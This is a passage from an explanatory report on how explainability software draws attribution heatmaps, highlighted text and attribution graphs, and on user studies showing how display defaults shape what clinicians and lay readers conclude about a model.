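By default, Captum draws a heatmap from near-white to dark blue, without the photograph or a colour bar. It adds up the scores for the three colour channels and then takes the absolute value, so scores with opposite signs cancel out. SmoothGrad takes the absolute values first.

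By default, Captum drops the sign, so the picture doesn't show which pixels counted against the prediction. Users can instead show only positive scores (in green), only negative scores (in red) or both. When showing both, Captum divides all the scores by the same number and makes zero white, which avoids two of the scaling faults described earlier. However, red and green are a poor pair for colour-blind readers.

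By default, Captum sets its outlier percentage to 2, which refers to 2% of the total attribution. This is easy to misread as clipping at the 98th percentile of pixels. Captum sorts the magnitudes, adds them up from the smallest, and sets the top of the scale to the score at which the running total reaches 98% of the whole. For pixels with magnitudes of 50, 10, 8, 4 and 2, the total is 74 and 98% of it is about 72.5. The running total passes 72.5 only when it includes the 50, so Captum clips nothing.

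In the fireboat photograph, the top 500 pixels held 7.7% of the attribution magnitude, so the top 2% that Captum clips by default must lie in about 130 pixels or fewer. Clipping at the 99th percentile would affect 10,000 pixels. Captum's default preserves the proportions between strong scores, but many of the weaker scores probably remain too faint to see.

Captum also scales every image separately, and its image function has no setting for a shared scale. If the value at the top of the scale is below 0.00001, the software warns that the result may be misleading but still stretches the scores over the full colour range. A colleague who receives only the picture will not see this warning. The optional colour bar doesn't help much, because it runs from 0 to 1 (or from −1 to 1 for signed scores) and does not show the original values.

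If the user asks for an overlay, Captum converts the photograph to greyscale and lays the heatmap over it at 50% opacity. The colour for zero is almost white, so the photograph loses about half its contrast even where the attribution is zero. In those areas, a black pixel turns mid-grey while a white one stays white.

Captum also had an interactive interface, Captum Insights, but Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* lists it as retired after version 0.8.0. Captum's remaining displays are functions that a programmer calls, so their default values matter more.

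### Other tools for images

The same scores can look very different in another package. TruLens' *Visualization Methods*, an older page with no version number, describes a heatmap that imitates the usual Grad-CAM display. TruLens blurs the scores with a radius of 10, colours them with the jet rainbow map and overlays them on the photograph at 50% opacity. An attribution that appears as scattered blue specks in Captum could become a few soft red patches with yellow rings in TruLens. A user who compared two attribution methods by drawing each with a different package would mostly see differences between the packages' display settings.

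TruLens can also dim the less important parts of the photograph. By default, it uses only positive scores, blurs them with a radius of 5 and dims every pixel whose blurred score is at or below the median. Half the image therefore stays bright, whether the evidence is concentrated on an animal's face or spread across the whole picture.

Vertex Explainable AI, a Google Cloud service that returns explanations along with predictions, outlines regions instead of colouring pixels and shows only positive scores by default for Integrated Gradients, according to *Configure feature-based visualization settings*. If the user asks for both positive and negative scores, it shows positive ones in green and negative ones in pink. For XRAI, which works on regions of an image, the default colour map is viridis.

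The service also removes weak scores. Version 1.40.0 of a Google Cloud client library sets the lower cut-off to the 62nd percentile and the upper one to the 99.9th, and does not display the photograph underneath. *Class ExplanationMetadata.InputMetadata.Visualization (1.48.0)*, a later Google Cloud reference page, still gives 62 as the lower cut-off. The documentation describes both settings as excluding scores from the highlighted areas. Taken literally, this means the upper cut-off would delete the strongest 1,000 pixels in an image of a million. It more likely caps their scores, as Sundararajan and colleagues do, but a user could not tell from the description.

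Google Cloud's sample configuration for Integrated Gradients differs from these defaults. It raises the lower cut-off to 70 and lays the result over a greyscale photograph. The default settings therefore draw outlines from the top 38% of scores with no photograph, while the sample draws them from the top 30% over a photograph. A user could reasonably call either one the standard display. For XRAI, the guide recommends starting without clipping, because the colour gradient already separates strong regions from weak ones.

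LIME scores patches of an image, and by default its image function selects the five with the largest positive weights. The function returns a mask that shows only whether each patch was selected. If the five weights were 0.40, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02, all five patches would look equally important, although the first outweighs the other four combined. AUCMEDI, a package for classifying medical images, uses the same default. Its code (Frank Kramer Lab, *lime pro*) requests LIME's positive patches without setting their number, then rescales the mask to between 0 and 1 and treats it as a heatmap, although it has only two levels.

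VisuaLIME's developers wrote their own drawing code after finding, in a demonstration project, that the original LIME gave them very little control over how the explanation looked. Their example colours positive patches green and negative ones red.

### SHAP's charts

The SHAP software package draws several kinds of chart for tabular data, including the waterfall chart. This chart starts at the bottom with the average applicant's score and gives each feature a row, with the smallest contribution first. For the rejected loan applicant from earlier, the average is 42 and the attributions are −2 for years in the job, +10 for income and −16 for missed payments. The running score therefore moves from 42 to 40, then up to 50, and finally down to 34, the applicant's actual score. Red bars mark features that raise the score, and blue bars mark those that lower it.

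By default, SHAP's waterfall plot has at most ten rows. If the model has more features, the plot combines the smallest contributions in the last row. In the example on SHAP's documentation page *waterfall plot*, where a model predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 a year, three features share a row. Combining contributions keeps the sum correct but can hide effects that cancel out. If the three smallest contributions were +3, −3 and +0.1, the combined bar would show only +0.1.

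The units can also surprise readers. For classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular method for tabular data, SHAP explains the output in log-odds by default. A log-odds of 0 is a probability of 50%, and negative values are lower probabilities. Bar lengths are proportional to the contributions in log-odds, but equal bars do not mean equal changes in probability. A contribution of +1 raises a prediction of 50% to 73%, but raises one of 95% only to 98%.

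A force plot puts the same contributions into a single horizontal bar. Red segments on one side show contributions that raise the output, blue segments on the other show those that lower it, and the two sides meet at the prediction. To avoid crowding, SHAP labels a feature only if the magnitude of its contribution is more than 5% of the total magnitude. For the loan applicant the total is 28 and the cut-off is 1.4, so all three features get a label. A plot of 20 contributions of equal magnitude would have no labels, because each would be exactly 5% of the total. Users can switch the tick marks from log-odds to probabilities, but this changes only the numbers on the axis.

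SHAP corrected the labelling threshold for negative contributions in version 0.45.0, released in March 2024. A force plot made with an earlier version could be missing labels for a reason unrelated to the model.

The beeswarm plot summarises many predictions. Each feature has a row, each person is a dot in that row, and the dot's horizontal position is the feature's attribution for that person. According to SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, the colour shows the feature's own value, with red for high and blue for low. The applicant with three missed payments would be a red dot on the left of the beeswarm but a blue bar in the waterfall, although both show the same attribution of −16. A reader who learned the colours from one chart could easily misread the other, though the beeswarm does display a colour bar labelled "Feature value" by default.

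By default, SHAP's beeswarm plot shows the ten features with the highest average magnitude. Suppose one feature contributes 2 points for each of 100 people, while another contributes 50 points for two of them and nothing for the rest. Their averages are 2 and 1, so the first ranks higher, even though the second decided the outcome for two people. SHAP's guide suggests sorting by the largest magnitude to find such cases. That setting seems better for a lender checking whether the model treats a small group of applicants oddly.

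### A taxonomy of charts for tabular data

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) developed a common way of describing charts that explain a single prediction from tabular data. They started from four surveys of visualisation tools and a list of explainability resources, and kept the tools with publicly available code, which left 26 visualisations from 20 tools. The first author worked through these in progressively larger batches, consulting the others, and recorded how each display conveys a feature's effect on the prediction.

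The result is a list of 27 yes-or-no dimensions. Many record whether a visual element, such as colour, position, a bar or a printed number, shows a particular kind of information, such as the direction or magnitude of a feature's effect, or the model's output. Others record whether the display shows this information explicitly or leaves the reader to infer it, whether it groups feature values into ranges, and whether it shows a base value. The last four record the type of explanation.

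The table compares three of the tools on eight of the dimensions. A ceteris-paribus profile is a graph that shows how the model's output would change if one feature took other values and everything else stayed the same.

| Dimension | SHAP waterfall | LIME | Ceteris-paribus profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shows direction of effect | Yes | Yes | No |
| Direction is explicit | Yes | Yes | No |
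| Magnitude is explicit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bars show the model's output | Yes | Yes | No |
| Feature values are in ranges | No | Yes | No |
| Shows other inputs and their outputs | No | No | Yes |
| Shows additive contributions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shows sensitivity to changes | No | No | Yes |

LIME's display for tabular data has three parts: bars for the probability of each class, bars in two directions for the feature weights, and a table of the applicant's values. It differs from a waterfall on only one of these eight dimensions, although the two look quite different. The profiles differ most from the other displays. Readers have to judge a feature's importance from how much the line moves up and down, but they can also see what could change the outcome. On the loan applicant's income graph, for example, the line would reach the pass mark at 72 thousand.

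The taxonomy lets researchers change one characteristic of a chart at a time in an experiment, as Kaufman and colleagues later did. However, none of its 27 dimensions covers how many features appear, where the cut-offs lie or how the software scales the bars. One dimension records whether colour shows direction, but not which colour stands for which direction, and this varies between tools. ELI5, another package in the taxonomy, uses a table with green and red rows.

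| Tool | Raises the output | Lowers the output |
|---|---|---|
| Captum, signed scores | Green | Red |
| Google Cloud, Integrated Gradients | Green | Pink |
| ELI5 | Green | Red |
| SHAP, waterfall and force plots | Red | Blue |
| LIME, tabular data | Orange | Blue |

Red means opposite things in SHAP and ELI5. Either convention works, but an organisation that uses both packages should probably pick one set of colours.

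### Coloured tokens and source passages

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the most common display colours the background of each token by its attribution score. SHAP uses red for tokens that raise the model's output and blue for tokens that lower it, so if the model scores how positive a film review is, praise appears in red.

By default, SHAP hides the numbers that the colours represent until the reader clicks on a token. It may also merge neighbouring tokens. In the phrase "not bad", for example, most of the effect may come from the combination and very little from either word alone. If the separate effects are less than 1% of the combined effect, SHAP colours the phrase as a single block. This is a sensible default, because splitting the score between the two words would suggest that each had an effect by itself.

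Captum colours words green for positive scores and red for negative ones. Beside the text, it prints the predicted class, its probability and the class the colours refer to, and it includes a legend by default. It rescales scores for images but not for text, where it treats anything above 1 as 1 and anything below −1 as −1. Words with scores of 1 and 3 therefore get the same green. A word with a score of 0.01 stays white, so if all the scores in a sentence are that small, the text looks as if no word mattered, unless the programmer scales the scores first.

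Captum's two colours are also unbalanced. Against a white page, a word with a score of −1 (the strongest red) stands out about twice as much as one with a score of +1 (the strongest green). This is because the red is at about 55 and the green at about 78 on the perceptual lightness scale from 0 to 100 that Kovesi uses. The code gives the green a lower nominal lightness than the red, 50% compared with 60%, but this measure doesn't account for people seeing green as much lighter than red.

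These displays were designed largely for classifiers, which give one answer per text. When a model generates text, each output token has its own set of attributions. A 200-token prompt and a 100-token answer produce 20,000 scores for the prompt alone. The software can show the scores for one output token at a time, which is slow to read, or combine them, which hides the differences between parts of the answer.

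Highlighting whole source passages reduces the problem. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a method much like LIME's. It deletes random sentences from the documents given to the model, measures how the probability of the original answer changes, and fits a linear model to the results. Each source sentence gets one score for a chosen statement in the answer, and an interface can highlight the highest-scoring ones.

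These highlights look the same as ordinary citations in a chatbot's answer, but they are meant to show which passages the model relied on. A citation points to a passage that supports the statement, whether or not the model relied on it. For example, if a model memorised a country's capital in training and would give the same answer without the document, the sentence naming the capital would be a good citation but have an attribution near zero.

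### Attribution graphs

Coloured tokens connect the input to the output but leave out everything in between. Anthropic's attribution graph traces intermediate steps inside a language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build one. The method first trains a second network to imitate parts of the original model using "features", units that are active only occasionally and often have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas". These features are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons.

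The attribution graph covers a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, and the most likely next tokens. It also has error nodes, which represent the parts of the original model's computation that the substitute model does not reproduce. Each edge gives the direct contribution of one node to another, calculated as the first node's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph has a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to the answer, "Austin".

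Even a short prompt can produce a graph with thousands of nodes, so the software prunes it. It rescales each node's incoming edges so that their magnitudes add up to 1, then multiplies the rescaled values along each path to the output. If "Texas" supplies half of the input to an "Austin" feature, and that feature supplies 40% of the input to the answer, "Texas" has 20% influence along this path. A node's total influence is the sum over all its paths to the output.

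The software then ranks the nodes and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 80% of the total influence. With six nodes holding 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 6% and 4%, it would keep the first three. A similar rule for edges keeps those that account for 98% of the influence. The default therefore omits up to a fifth of the node influence and reduces the graph to roughly a tenth of its nodes. Heatmaps have similar coverage settings, but this one is unusually explicit because the designer specifies the share of influence to keep instead of a number of rows or a percentile of pixels.

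Anthropic released open-source code for making these graphs in May 2025, and Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research, hosts an interactive version. Users can generate graphs for several open-weight models, see examples of text that activates each feature, and change the pruning thresholds. They can also group related features under one label, as Anthropic's researchers did by hand for their published diagrams. A diagram with five or six labelled boxes therefore reflects human judgement as well as the pruning rule.

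The 80% figure also applies only to influence that the graph can represent. To keep contributions additive, the method holds the model's attention patterns fixed. These patterns determine which earlier tokens the model draws information from at each point. The graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt, but not why the model drew on the Dallas token. Lowering the pruning threshold would not add that explanation.

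## Experiments on heatmaps over images

Researchers can test how much a heatmap's display style matters by drawing the same attributions in several ways and asking people to judge the results. Since the model and the scores stay the same, any systematic difference in the answers comes from the display. Such experiments are fairly rare. Zhao and colleagues note that most studies of visual explanations use one display style and measure how well the explanations help people reason about the model.

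### Masks, contours and heatmaps

Zhao and colleagues recruited 90 people and assigned 30 each to masks, contours or heatmaps. In each of 60 trials, participants saw a photograph with one object outlined and a three-by-three grid of pictures of a single Grad-CAM map. All nine used the participant's assigned style but varied its settings, which were the cut-off for masks, the lowest score with a line for contours, and the two clipping points for heatmaps. Participants selected every picture they thought captured the object well, and could choose none or all nine. The researchers had shown one picture at a time in earlier tests, but the answers varied widely and depended on the order of the pictures.

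The researchers asked participants to check whether the highlighted regions covered most of the object, stayed mostly within it and included its most characteristic parts. The number of pictures participants selected therefore measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The researchers computed maps for each of the network's top five guesses, so some maps explained the score for a class other than the object participants were judging. For example, a map could fit a polar bear well but explain the network's score for another animal.

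The experiment used imperfect maps because the style of display is unlikely to matter when a map fits the object closely or misses it altogether. Suppose an object covers 100 pixels. A map that highlights 400 pixels, 90 of them on the object, covers nearly all of the object but spills far over its edges. A map that highlights only 20 pixels, 18 of them on the object, hardly spills over but misses most of the object. These maps look very different, but they score similarly on the standard measure of overlap, which divides the area shared by the map and the object by the total area that either covers. The first scores 90/410, or 0.22, and the second scores 18/102, or 0.18.

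Participants accepted more pictures in every style as overlap rose. Each 0.1 increase in overlap added about 0.85 accepted pictures out of nine for contours and 0.80 for heatmaps, compared with 0.44 for masks (slopes of 8.53, 7.96 and 4.36). Style had no significant effect by itself, and contours and heatmaps did not differ significantly.

Zhao and colleagues think participants used the extra detail in the heatmaps to discount weak regions. For one photograph of a polar bear, one participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps, while another accepted only three of the masks. The masks split the bear into two pieces. The heatmaps showed a dim area between two bright ones, and the first participant apparently disregarded the dim area.

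Part of the difference may come from the choice of settings. With a cut-off near zero, a mask highlights almost the whole photograph, whereas a contour plot at the same setting still has inner rings around the peak. Fewer of the nine masks than of the contour plots could therefore have fitted the object. For a designer who chose one sensible cut-off, the disadvantage of using a mask might be smaller than the slopes indicate.

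Participants also accepted more maps that spilled over the object (3.59 of nine pictures on average) than maps that missed part of it (2.41). For maps that spilled over, the averages were 4.24 with contours, 3.90 with heatmaps and 2.63 with masks. This tolerance favours methods like Grad-CAM, whose enlarged maps tend to be broad and soft. People may therefore accept a map that includes much of the background, even though the model may have relied on that background.

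Participants also accepted more pictures when a map had a few concentrated bright regions than when its scores varied in a complicated way across the image, especially if the map spilled over the object. Viewers therefore favor simpler maps, whether or not the model's reasoning was simple.

### Missed features and irrelevant ones

The ophthalmologists who compared displays for Sundararajan and colleagues were much less tolerant of extra highlighting. Five board-certified specialists took part, and two judged each retinal photograph. They first graded it for diabetic retinopathy without help. They then saw two drawings of the same Integrated Gradients scores, side by side in random order, and chose the one that better supported their assessment. They could also give reasons, such as a drawing missing important features or highlighting irrelevant ones.

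The specialists compared a plain map, with linear scaling, to one clipped at the 30th and 95th percentiles on 87 photographs. They preferred the plain map about two to one. The plain map missed important features more often, which explained most of the cases where a specialist preferred the clipped map, but the clipped map more often highlighted features the specialists considered irrelevant. They saw little value in showing more once a display covered the essential signs of disease.

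Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that their clipping was probably too aggressive. Clipping at the 95th percentile sets five times as many pixels to maximum brightness as clipping at the 99th. A milder setting might have worked better, so the result does not show that clipping is a bad choice in general.

On 51 photographs, the specialists compared the clipped map with outlines of its most important regions. They made two judgements per photograph and preferred the outlines in 66 of the 102. In 31 of the other 36, the specialist complained of missed features, probably because a tidying step removes small specks before the software draws the outlines. This step can make the outlines on a photograph of a dog easier to read. But some early signs of diabetic retinopathy are small specks, so the outlines on a retinal scan can leave them out.

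The plain map and the outlines both beat the clipped map, but the researchers had no time to compare the two directly, so we don't know which the specialists would have preferred. The researchers also calculated the error bars as if every judgement were independent, although all the judgements came from the same five specialists. One specialist with strong preferences could therefore have shifted the result noticeably.

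The experiment measured preference rather than diagnostic accuracy, a more basic limitation that Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had chosen a task in which the specialists could readily find the signs of disease themselves, and the specialists had already graded each photograph, so they may simply have preferred the map that matched their own findings.

The complaint about irrelevant features is ambiguous for the same reason. If the model did use the notch as a clue, a map that highlights the notch is correct, and a specialist who gives the map a low rating is blaming the display for a fault in the model. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the model may sometimes be using a useful sign that specialists have not learned to look for.

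People probably reacted differently to extra highlighting because their tasks differed. A viewer can easily ignore a bright patch beside a polar bear, but a doctor has to check a bright spot on a retina. Heatmap settings that work well for everyday photographs are therefore a poor guide for medical images.

### Letting readers adjust the display

If the right amount of highlighting depends on the image and the reader, interfaces could provide a slider, as Sundararajan and colleagues suggest. A second analysis by Zhao and colleagues supports the idea that no single setting suits every map. For masks and contours, participants preferred low cut-offs when a map missed part of the object and higher ones when it extended beyond the object.

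For heatmaps, the lower clipping point influenced participants' choices most. When the two clipping points were centred on the middle of the scale, participants responded in much the same way to a heatmap of the full range as to one that stretched a narrow band of scores over all the colours. This may not hold for pixel-level methods such as Integrated Gradients, whose scores are far more skewed than those of the smooth Grad-CAM maps in the experiment.

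Zhao and colleagues also built a prototype in which a designer moves a slider and sees how likely people are to accept the map at each setting. However, people most readily accept settings that make the highlighted area match the object. If a network relied mainly on an animal and partly on the snow behind it, raising the cut-off until the snow disappeared would make people more likely to accept the map but would hide the network's use of the snow.

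Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, tested mock-up explanations of a bird classifier, including heatmaps, with 24 people who had varying knowledge of birds and machine learning. One version of the heatmap was static, another had a slider that grew or shrank the highlighted area, and a third named the part of the bird nearest the user's cursor. A fourth let users edit the bird, for example by changing the colour of its wing, and see how the heatmap changed.

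Participants significantly preferred the hover labels to the static version. Half said that sliders made explanations less overwhelming, but participants did not rank sliders significantly higher than static displays. The rankings also covered two other kinds of explanation, so they do not show preferences for heatmaps alone.

For heatmaps, the slider controlled a mask with no gradation, while the static version kept its full range of colours, so Panigrahi and colleagues say the two cannot be compared directly. A slider that kept the colours might have done better, since people in the earlier experiment responded less favourably to masks as overlap increased.

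Users found the editable version harder to handle. Its six editable features gave 64 possible birds, and half the participants found the edits overwhelming. They usually changed one feature at a time and changed it back before trying another. Even so, 20 of the 24 participants thought the editable version was useful for understanding how the model worked in general. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend showing a good static view by default and offering interaction as an option. They also warn that people might keep adjusting an explanation until it confirms what they already believed.

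Radiologists in the interview study *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted a simpler control that would turn the heatmap on or off over the original X-ray with a click. Many of them wanted to form their own impression before consulting the AI. The request seems sensible, and a switch avoids having to choose one level of heatmap transparency for everyone, but the radiologists' preference is not evidence that people read X-rays better with one.

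These experiments did little to test opacity. Zhao and colleagues always placed the photograph beside the heatmap, and Sundararajan and colleagues varied the clipping and outlines. Their results are therefore little help in judging the half-transparent overlays that Captum and TruLens draw.

### Colour and confidence

In the colour-map experiment by Labarta and colleagues, each participant judged 16 predictions, with heatmaps from one attribution method shown in all three colour maps. Participants did little better than chance, yet on average they reported 73% confidence in their judgements.

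Participants also tended to side with the model. The study reports a recall of 0.696 and a specificity of 0.332. If "the prediction is correct" counts as the positive answer, which seems likely, they accepted about 70% of the model's correct predictions and 67% of its wrong ones, so the heatmaps hardly helped them tell the two apart. The experiment had no condition without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether the heatmaps caused this trust or people assumed that the model was usually right.

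The accessibility finding depends on which conventional colour map cividis is compared with. Labarta and colleagues compared participants with and without a visual impairment separately for each map. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation between the groups), the gap in confidence was 0.46 for cividis, compared with 0.30 for blue–white–red and 0.52 for coolwarm, a softer blue-to-red map.

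For every colour map, the study lists 377 people without an impairment and 78 with one. With groups that large, a gap of 0.46 should give a p-value far below the reported 0.0016. The comparison for cividis probably included fewer people than the table lists, so the apparent disadvantage of the accessible map is less certain.

Preferences for colour also vary with the reader's job. In *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*, 59% of clinicians preferred a colour heatmap on chest X-rays, while 69% of radiologists preferred a greyscale one. Radiologists often look for faint differences between greys and may dislike anything that obscures them. If a hospital uses the same default for both groups, one group will probably be dissatisfied.

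### Showing how certain the model is

A heatmap usually doesn't show how confident the model is, especially when the software scales each image separately. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons whether they would find a display of certainty more useful.

The surgeons looked at a still image from pituitary surgery on which an AI system had outlined the anatomy. The researchers added one of five kinds of information to the outlines, and the surgeons rated each kind by scoring five statements from 1 to 5.

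| Addition to the outlines | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Map of the model's certainty in each area | 4.18 |
| Percentage certainty for each structure | 4.08 |
| Score for similarity to the training images | 3.80 |
| Two similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 |

The surgeons did not rank the saliency map significantly higher than the outlines alone. One complained that the saliency map showed where the model was looking "but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Surgeons thought the certainty map could warn them where a boundary between structures was doubtful, but some found it cluttered, and they disagreed about whether to use it during an operation.

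The questionnaire probably favoured certainty displays somewhat, because one of its statements was that the display shows how accurate the prediction is, which a saliency map is not designed to do. The certainty map scored 4.32 on that statement and the saliency map 3.53. The gap was about half as large on whether the display helped surgeons understand how the AI works (4.00 against 3.62).

Khan and colleagues also drew all the overlays by hand, with invented values, on a single image. Some surgeons objected that the saliency map concentrated on obvious anatomy rather than the dangerous transitional areas, but no model produced that map, so their criticism applies to the illustration. The study is decent evidence that surgeons want to know how certain a system is, but it cannot show whether they would interpret a real certainty map correctly.

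### When the preferred display is not the best one

Several experiments in radiology measure how people read images with different displays. Most use commercial detection software, which marks suspected abnormalities on an X-ray. The colours may show the software's confidence in a finding instead of each pixel's contribution to the output, so these marks are not strictly attributions. But the design problem is similar, and the experiments can test whether the display people like is the one that helps them.

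In *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* (Hong, Hwang and colleagues, 2023), five trainee radiologists read 249 chest X-rays three times, at least a month apart. The same software marked abnormalities with an outline and a printed confidence score, with a heatmap whose colour showed confidence, or with both. Sensitivity in the table is the share of abnormal X-rays on which the trainee correctly identified an abnormality.

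| Display | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outline and score | 68.2% | 75.2% |
| Heatmap | 70.3% | 76.5% |
| Both | 71.5% | 77.0% |

On these measures, the combined display was significantly better than the outline, while the heatmap alone did not differ significantly from either. With the combined display, trainees correctly identified on average about five more of the 162 abnormal X-rays than with the outline, a modest but worthwhile gain from a change in how the explanation is drawn. Three of the five trainees liked the combined display best, but it was also rated the most visually tiring, which could matter more over a full working day than in an experiment.

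The software alone had a sensitivity of 84.6%, so the trainees must have rejected many of its correct marks in every format. Drawing the marks more clearly does little to persuade readers who have decided not to believe the software.

*Observer performance and eye-tracking variations as a function of AI output format* found even smaller effects on decisions. Eight readers assessed chest X-rays for COVID with no AI output or with one of four kinds: a single word, a graph of probabilities, a heatmap, or a heatmap with a graph. Most of their decisions were already correct without AI. The output changed about 1% of decisions for the better and fewer than 1% for the worse. More complex displays tended to take longer to read and made readers look back and forth more often between the X-ray and the AI output.

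*Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces* (Tang, Lai and colleagues, 2023) shows the clearest conflict between preference and performance. Ten radiologists looked for lung nodules and masses on 140 chest X-rays, without AI and with three versions of the AI's output. The researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal X-ray as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one (0.5 for a reader who guesses).

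The radiologists scored 0.82 without AI and 0.87 with text alone, a significant improvement. They scored 0.77 with text and a confidence score, and 0.80 with text, a confidence score and an overlay on the image. Neither result differed significantly from the score without AI. Yet eight of the ten radiologists preferred the version with the overlay.

The results do not clearly show that the overlay itself caused the drop to 0.77. The estimates are noisy, and the drop was not significant, although it was as large as the gain from plain text. The reported tests compare each version with no AI, not with the other versions, and adding the overlay to the text and score did not lower the average.

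Tang and colleagues limited readers to 25 seconds per X-ray, which may have made the more complex versions harder to use. This would fit the eye-tracking result, since a time limit is a bigger problem for displays that take longer to read. Radiologists without a time limit might do better with the overlay, though they would also spend longer on each image.

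## Experiments on highlighted text

Words, unlike pixels, vary in size, so when software colours the background of each word, the amount of colour depends on the word's length as well as its score. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether word length and other features of a text affect what readers conclude about the model.

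Their display kept the hue at red and the brightness at maximum, and set the colour's saturation equal to the word's score. A score of 0 gave white, 0.5 gave pink, and 1 gave pure red. They used a fixed-width font, so the coloured area was proportional to the number of characters. If "disappointing" and "bad" have the same score, they get the same shade, but "disappointing" has more than four times as much coloured area. Readers who judge importance partly by the total amount of colour will overrate the longer word.

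### Separating colour from other influences

In the first study, 50 crowdworkers each read 150 short sentences from online reviews, with every word highlighted. For each sentence, they rated how important one randomly chosen word was to a model that was supposedly classifying the review's sentiment, on a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). This produced 7,500 ratings.

The scores behind the colours were random, and each participant saw a different set. A real sentiment model would probably give "horrible" a high score, so a high rating from a reader could reflect either the dark red or the word's meaning. Random scores avoid this problem because "horrible" and "the" are each as likely to be pale as dark. The researchers also didn't need to decide what rating a given shade deserved, because they could check whether readers rated the same shade differently in different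 contexts.

Comparing the average ratings of long and short words would still not isolate the effect of word length, because long words may be rarer or more emotional than short ones, and some people give higher ratings to everything. Schuff and colleagues therefore used a generalised additive mixed model, which estimates the separate contribution of each factor. It treats each rating as reflecting an underlying continuous score, which is the sum of contributions from colour, word length, sentence length and other factors, with an adjustment for each participant's rating habits.

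Cut-offs then convert the total into a rating. In the first study, totals between 3.29 and 5.15 gave a rating of 4, and totals between 5.15 and 7.10 gave a rating of 5. If a word's colour and other properties gave a total of 4.9 and its length added 0.5, the predicted rating would rise from 4 to 5. Each numerical factor has a curve instead of a single weight, so its effect can rise and then fall. The fitting procedure flattens any curve that doesn't help predict the ratings.

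### What changed the ratings

Colour had by far the largest effect, so readers broadly understood that darker words were more important. Other factors also mattered, and the researchers ran two more studies to see which effects would recur. In one, 25 people gave 3,750 ratings of German sentences, supposedly from a fact-checking model. In the other, 60 people gave 9,000 ratings of English review sentences, with real scores from Integrated Gradients.

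| Significant effect on ratings | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Display order | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of score within sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentiment of word | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Frequency of word in the language | No | No | Yes |
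| Position in sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Capitalisation | No | Yes | No |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

The Integrated Gradients study split its 9,000 ratings among three displays, so only about 3,000 were for the ordinary heatmap. That is less than half the number in the first study, which may be why some effects did not recur.

Word length was the most consistent unintended influence. In the first study, which used English text, ratings rose with length up to about eight characters, as expected if people respond to the extra colour on longer words, and then fell. In German, they levelled off at around 15 characters. Schuff and colleagues could not fully explain the fall in English, so the amount of colour probably accounts for only part of the effect of length.

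The effects of sentence length and rank suggest that people compare the words in a sentence instead of judging each shade against a fixed scale. A medium pink looked more important when the other words were paler. One participant counted four shades in a sentence and gave the third darkest a 3. Ratings were lower in longer sentences, perhaps because these usually contain a wider range of shades and readers are less sure what counts as the maximum. A legend showing pure red and white might help, but the studies did not test one.

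Ratings also rose as people worked through the 150 sentences. The researchers suspect that participants were cautious at first, in case a more extreme example came later. The rise levelled off about halfway through in German but continued to the end in English. Someone who checks a model by reading a handful of highlighted examples may therefore judge them differently from someone who has read hundreds.

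The effect of sentiment is more troubling because it suggests that readers partly replace the explanation with their own opinion. Participants gave strongly positive or negative words higher ratings than mild words in the same colour. Psychologists use the term attribute substitution for answering an easier question (what would matter to me?) in place of a hard one (what mattered to the model?). One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they could not see why a full stop would be important. But a model can rely on punctuation, and a highlight that reveals this is useful only if the reader believes it.

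Direct evidence for this effect is limited. It was the weakest of the significant effects in the first study (p = 0.0065), and the Integrated Gradients study did not reproduce it. However, the study with random scores is the better test, because a real sentiment model probably gives emotional words dark colours anyway, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their meaning from that of their colour.

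The German study also points towards substitution. Readers rated numbers and expressions of time, such as "today", as more important than punctuation highlighted in the same colour. The difference was 1.70 for expressions of time and 1.39 for numbers on the model's underlying scale, where one step in the rating corresponds to about 1.7 on average. People use times and numbers to check facts, just as they use emotional words to judge reviews.

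Participants' comments revealed another problem with pale colours. Some treated very lightly shaded words as uncoloured, and one guessed that the model "probably didn't even notice" a surname. Designers therefore can't rely on a faint tint to distinguish a small score from zero.

### Bar charts and corrected colours

Schuff and colleagues tested two remedies in the Integrated Gradients study. The first replaced the coloured backgrounds with a bar for each word. Every bar had the same drawing area regardless of the word's length, with the top marking a score of 1 and the bottom a score of 0.

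The bars eliminated the effect of word length, as the researchers had predicted. Ratings were lower overall than with colours but rose with the score in much the same way. The effect of rank persisted, although the researchers had expected the bars' fixed top and bottom to stop readers from comparing words with one another.

The second remedy kept the colours but adjusted them to cancel the predicted errors. For each word, software used the statistical model from the first study to predict how important the word would look in its own sentence and how important the same score would look in a neutral reference context. It made the word paler if the first prediction was higher and darker if it was lower. Because changing one word's shade alters the rank of the others, the software made small adjustments over repeated passes through the sentence.

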